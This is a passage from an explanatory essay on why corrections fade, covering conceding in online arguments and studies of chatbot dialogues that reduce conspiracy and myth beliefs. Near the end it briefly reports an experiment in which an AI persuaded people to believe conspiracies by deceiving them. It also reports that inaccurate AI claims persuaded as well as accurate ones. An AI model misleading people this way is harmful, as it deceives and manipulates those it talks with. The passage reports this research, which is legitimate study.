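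This makes it hard for people to notice their own reversals. Suppose Ruth accepts Colin's correction, forgets it, and believes in the inspectors again by the spring. If a neighbour asks whether she ever doubted the story, she may honestly say no. Colin, who remembers her concession, may think she is lying or was never sincere. Wolfe and Williams studied a belief that changed once, so applying their result to one that changes and then changes back is an extrapolation. But people in the one-month memory study made a similar error when they remembered corrections as confirmations.

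People who do change their minds for good may later feel that they more or less always held their new view, and conclude that arguing never changes anyone's opinion.

### Conceding now or thinking it over

People on forums about reasoning well have long discussed why arguers so rarely concede. One reason, according to the 2012 blog post *Status and Changing your Mind*, is that admitting error means losing face. The post's author therefore often finishes a conversation still defending the old belief and only later starts acting on the new one. Having seen other people do the same, the author no longer presses for verbal agreement and just tries to be convincing.

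If this is common, counting concessions underestimates how many people an argument persuades. It would also be a reason to let people change their position without announcing defeat, for instance by treating the mistake as a misunderstanding. Other forum writers object that this spares people from learning to admit mistakes, and that a frank admission can earn respect. Another drawback, according to the blog post, is that people who never hear that they were convincing may stop trying.

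The evidence that people quietly change their minds after online arguments is anecdotal. A person who changes their behaviour months after an argument may have been persuaded by something else, and people who never changed are easy to overlook.

A different defence of stubbornness goes back to the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. A wrong argument can seem unanswerable because the reply may not occur to anyone until the next day. If people gave in whenever they were briefly stuck, the quickest talker would win. On this view, it is better for both sides to make the best case they can and reconsider later at leisure. This also lets onlookers hear both cases in full.

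Critics reply that an arguer who has no answer should say so. Saying "I can't answer that right now" is honest and doesn't commit the arguer to the opposite view. Defenders of stubbornness accept this but think a debate would make no progress if people stopped to reflect after every good point.

The disagreement depends partly on whether people reconsider afterwards, and research on belief persistence gives two reasons for doubt. Someone who spends an evening defending a claim also comes up with reasons for it, and in the firefighter experiments, writing down reasons made beliefs harder to give up. They may also have forgotten the other side's best point by the time they reflect. Waiting a day before conceding a difficult argument seems sensible, but only if they have the exchange in front of them when they reconsider. Waiting helps less with a plain matter of fact, such as whether a pipe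 burst, because Ruth can check it.

### Practical steps for people who argue online

No study has directly tested any of the steps below in real online arguments with a follow-up months later. "Tested" means an experiment in another setting supports or fails to support the step, and "inferred" means the step follows from other findings but nobody seems to have tested it.

| Step | Why it might help | Evidence |
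|---|---|---|
| Write down your view, and how sure you are, before a long argument | Memories of old beliefs drift towards new ones | Inferred |
| When you change your mind, write down what convinced you | You can tell later whether you found a flaw in it or just forgot it | Inferred |
| Save a link to the exchange and reread it if the claim comes up again | The correction no longer depends on memory | Inferred; rereading a fact-check lowered belief again in one set of experiments |
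| When correcting someone, give the false claim, the true version and the reason | The reader has something to put in the claim's place | Tested in surveys: both versions over a month, reasons over a week |
| Add a link to a fact-check for onlookers | It should make the correction more credible | Tested: no clear added benefit |
| Stay polite | The other person has less to resent | Inferred from a correlation |
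| If you were wrong, edit the original post as well as conceding below it | Later readers may see only the post | Inferred, with support from a simulation |
| Ask again after a few weeks instead of pressing for a concession | It gives the other person time, and shows whether the correction has lasted | Inferred |

If Ruth repeats the story in the spring, Colin could reply, "We talked about this in October, and here's the thread. They closed for two weeks to repair a burst pipe in the kitchen, not because of inspectors." The reply takes him a minute, and Ruth doesn't have to trust his memory or her own.

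## Corrections given in conversation with a chatbot

Colin could answer Ruth because he happened to know about the burst pipe. Someone who thinks the moon landings were faked might mention the waving flag, the shadows in the photographs or something an uncle said, and few friends could answer all three. A chatbot can usually reply to whichever reason the person gives. If the person mentions the flag, the chatbot can explain that a rod along the top edge held it out.

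A tailored reply might lower belief further than a standard fact-check, which may rebut arguments the person never relied on. Its effect might also last longer. For example, someone who believes the moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave will probably think of the flag again. If they stored the explanation that a rod held the flag out alongside that memory (co-activation), they may remember the explanation too. A general denial leaves the flag unexplained, so thinking of it later can revive the belief.

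### Conspiracy beliefs two months later

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested chatbot corrections on Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described a theory and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the description in one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The AI, which had been given the participant's reasons, then argued against the theory for three rounds. The conversation averaged about eight minutes. A control group talked with the AI about something unrelated.

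The conversations lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversations in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points in the second. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect was only 5.8 points among people who rated the theory as extremely important to their view of the world.

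The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return of belief at either point. The estimated change over two months was 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.24 to 2.31. Even if the 14% who missed the follow-up had fully returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Ordinary fact-checks have usually lost more than half their effect within a few weeks.

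These figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors. In June 2026, *Science* issued a notice by Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which said that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows in the public dataset. The researchers reported that a corrected analysis gave results with the same direction and significance, and about the same size. The description of their corrected dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, still reports a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. Brendan Nyhan, whose early experiments prompted much of the worry about backfire, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy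 theories*).

### Removing one feature at a time

The conversations might have worked because people see an AI as neutral, because the chatbot was friendly, or because it wrote so much. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 people. In the first, they changed one feature of the procedure for each group.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
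|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to be brief, which halved the length of its replies | 13.8 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Left participants' own evidence out of the statement they rated | 13.3 |
| Asked for the first rating before participants elaborated on their evidence | 10.3 |
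| Told the AI not to use facts or arguments | **3.8** |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. The AI still said that the theory was false, but it relied on analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The remaining 3.8-point drop in belief may overstate the AI's effect, because this experiment had no control group. In the second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had only discussed an unrelated subject.

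The second experiment also tested whether people needed a conversation. A single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, and a full dialogue lowered it by 14.6. After allowing for the control group, the message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect, though the true figure could plausibly be between 58% and 101%.

Trust in AI helped a little but wasn't necessary. When Costello and colleagues pooled this experiment with the two from 2024, people with relatively low trust in AI still moved by 10.7 points. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the dialogues work even when people think they are talking to a human.

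Facts and arguments therefore matter most. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than half the full effect, so friendliness or length could still contribute modestly.

The experiments don't show that facts have to address a person's own reasons to change their belief, because no group read a general rebuttal of the theory. Every version of the AI was given what the participant had written, and even the single message was tailored. The researchers measured belief only right after the conversation, so the results explain the initial drop but not why it lasted in the 2024 study.

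### An AI tutor and a textbook page

Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, compared a tailored dialogue with a general text. Their 375 participants rated 16 psychology myths, such as that people use only 10% of their brains, and explained why they believed the one they had rated highest. Some then discussed that myth with an AI for three rounds, in an adapted version of the procedure from the 2024 conspiracy study. Others read a textbook-style passage of similar length, and a control group chatted with the AI about something unrelated.

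The table shows average belief from 0 to 100 among people who completed every test.

| Group | Before | Just after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Unrelated chat | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

The AI tutor's lead over the textbook was 9.9 points at first, 13.5 after ten days and 9.4 after two months. Corbett and Tangen conclude that this advantage faded, because the difference was significant after ten days but not after two months. The averages give less support to this conclusion, since the lead shrank between the last two tests but ended about where it had started. With around 110 people in each group, a lead of that size can easily be significant at one test and not at the next.

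The effects of both corrections, measured against the control group, shrank over time. The AI tutor's effect fell from 33.1 points to 18.3, or 55% of its original size, and the textbook's fell from 23.2 to 8.9, or 38%. About two thirds of the decline in the tutor's effect came from the control group, whose belief dropped by ten points after the first session although nobody had corrected them. The researchers had selected each person's highest of 16 ratings, and such ratings tend to be lower the next time. Some people may also have looked up the myths after seeing them in repeated surveys.

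Unlike the dialogue, the passage was neither tailored nor interactive, and it addressed the myth only indirectly, through a general account of the science. A passage that named the myth and rebutted the usual reasons for believing it might have worked better.

### Political opinions after ten months

The longest follow-up comes from research on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for policies in text conversations with British participants. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and debating champions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

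In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who rated their attitudes again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. By the researchers' calculation, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. But the humans' remaining effect could have been as large as 1.9 points, about a quarter of the original, so this is not good evidence that arguments from an AI fade more slowly.

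This study measured attitudes rather than belief in corrected facts, so someone who returns to opposing a policy hasn't necessarily forgotten anything or made a mistake. It still shows that a conversation full of factual claims can have a large immediate effect that mostly fades. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and was 4.2 points less persuasive.

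### Judging new claims without the chatbot

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested over a month whether talking through false headlines with a chatbot also teaches people to recognise new ones. In three sessions two weeks apart, 67 people judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the same items with an AI that searched the web and argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

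Participants' accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points while the AI was helping them. When they judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session, and the whole decline came from fake items.

Rani and colleagues suggest that people had come to depend on the AI. However, accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the AI that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which was not statistically significant. People may instead have been tired after several long conversations, or have briefly stopped trying once the AI had done the work. The study also had no group that practised without an AI, and each person judged only four new items at the end of a session. The results give good reason to doubt that the conversations taught people to detect fakes, but they can't establish that the conversations damaged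 an ability people already had.

The way the chatbot talked might matter. Participants whose AI asked more guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before consulting it, while those whose AI gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse. These are correlations from a small sample, and people who reason well may lead a chatbot to ask more questions.

Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested a chatbot designed to ask questions. About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore saw real photographs with misleading captions. The chatbot took some of them through five steps, such as comparing the picture with the caption and checking the source, before giving its verdict. Others read a written explanation, got links to sources or received no correction.

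Only the chatbot significantly improved people's judgement of the claims, and its effect was tiny (*d* = 0.10). All three corrections made people slightly less willing to share false claims, and by about the same amount. A week later, the chatbot group's accuracy had fallen by 0.10 points on a five-point scale relative to the control group, more than the 0.07 points it had gained, though the decline was not quite significant (p = .090).

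Jaidka and colleagues think the chatbot encouraged people to trust its verdict instead of learning its method. They argue that the decline in accuracy is real, but the results differed across the three countries. In India, accuracy fell as much on new claims as on repeated ones. In Singapore, it fell only on repeated claims, and in the United States there was no consistent effect. It is safer to conclude that the chatbot had no lasting benefit than that it made people less accurate.

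Reliance on a chatbot would matter less if people could tell when it was wrong. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones.

Conversations with an AI can create conspiracy beliefs as well as reduce them. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued for theories that participants had been unsure about. In a debriefing afterwards, the researchers told participants that the AI had deceived them, and a second AI conversation corrected the first one's false claims.

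### Why the conspiracy results look more durable

The next table compares the effects measured against a control group. It leaves out the month-long study of news items, which had no control group.

| What people judged | Delay | Effect at first | Effect later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own conspiracy theory, after an AI dialogue | 2 months | 16.8 points | No significant loss | Most or all |
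| A psychology myth, after an AI dialogue | 2 months | 33.1 points | 18.3 points | 55% |
| A psychology myth, after a textbook passage | 2 months | 23.2 points | 8.9 points | 38% |
| A political policy, after an AI dialogue | About 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| A political policy, after a human dialogue | About 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5%, not significant |
| Captions on news photographs, after a chatbot dialogue | 1 week | *d* = 0.10 | No advantage | None detected |

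The difference in delay explains part of the contrast between conspiracy theories and policies. If an effect shrank by the same proportion every month and 14% remained after ten months, about two thirds would have remained after two. Persuasion usually fades fastest at first, so the real share at two months was probably lower. Nobody knows what the conspiracy believers would have said after ten months.

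Both follow-ups came after two months, so delay can't explain the difference between conspiracy theories and psychology myths. But the choice of measure makes this difference look larger than it is. The main evidence for durability in the conspiracy study is that belief hardly changed in the two months after the conversation. By that standard, the AI tutor's corrections also largely lasted, since belief in the myths rose by only 4.8 points after an initial drop of 38.9. The tutor's effect looks much less durable in the table because belief in the control group was falling at the same time. The choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because even the cautious estimate for the conspiracy study, 12.7 points, is about three quarters of the original effect.

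Measurement matters more for the photographs because many of the claims in the later test were new to the participants, so a person could remember every correction and still score badly. The initial effect was also so small that a modest loss would have made it undetectable.

The depth of the conversation seems a poor explanation, at least if length is a fair measure of depth. The political conversations lasted longer than the ones about conspiracy theories, but their effects had mostly gone by the follow-up. Participants in the conspiracy study first wrote out their own reasons, which may have helped them connect the rebuttal with the belief, but participants in the psychology study wrote out theirs too.

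The subject may matter more. People's views of a tax or a benefit depend partly on their values, and they keep hearing arguments on both sides in the news. Someone who believes the moon landing was faked may never have heard about the rod that held the flag out, and is unlikely to come across a good reply to it in the next two months. That would fit Coppock's finding that the effects of new information tend to last longer than those of a change in emphasis. It would also suggest that a correction's effect fades faster for theories whose supporters keep producing new evidence, but the published follow-up doesn't test this.

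In a stronger test of tailoring, some believers would get an answer to their own reasons, others would get an equally detailed general rebuttal, and a control group would get neither. Researchers would follow all three groups for ten months and also ask what they remember. If tailoring works because people link the rebuttal to their reason for believing the theory, those who still remember the reason should also remember what was wrong with it.
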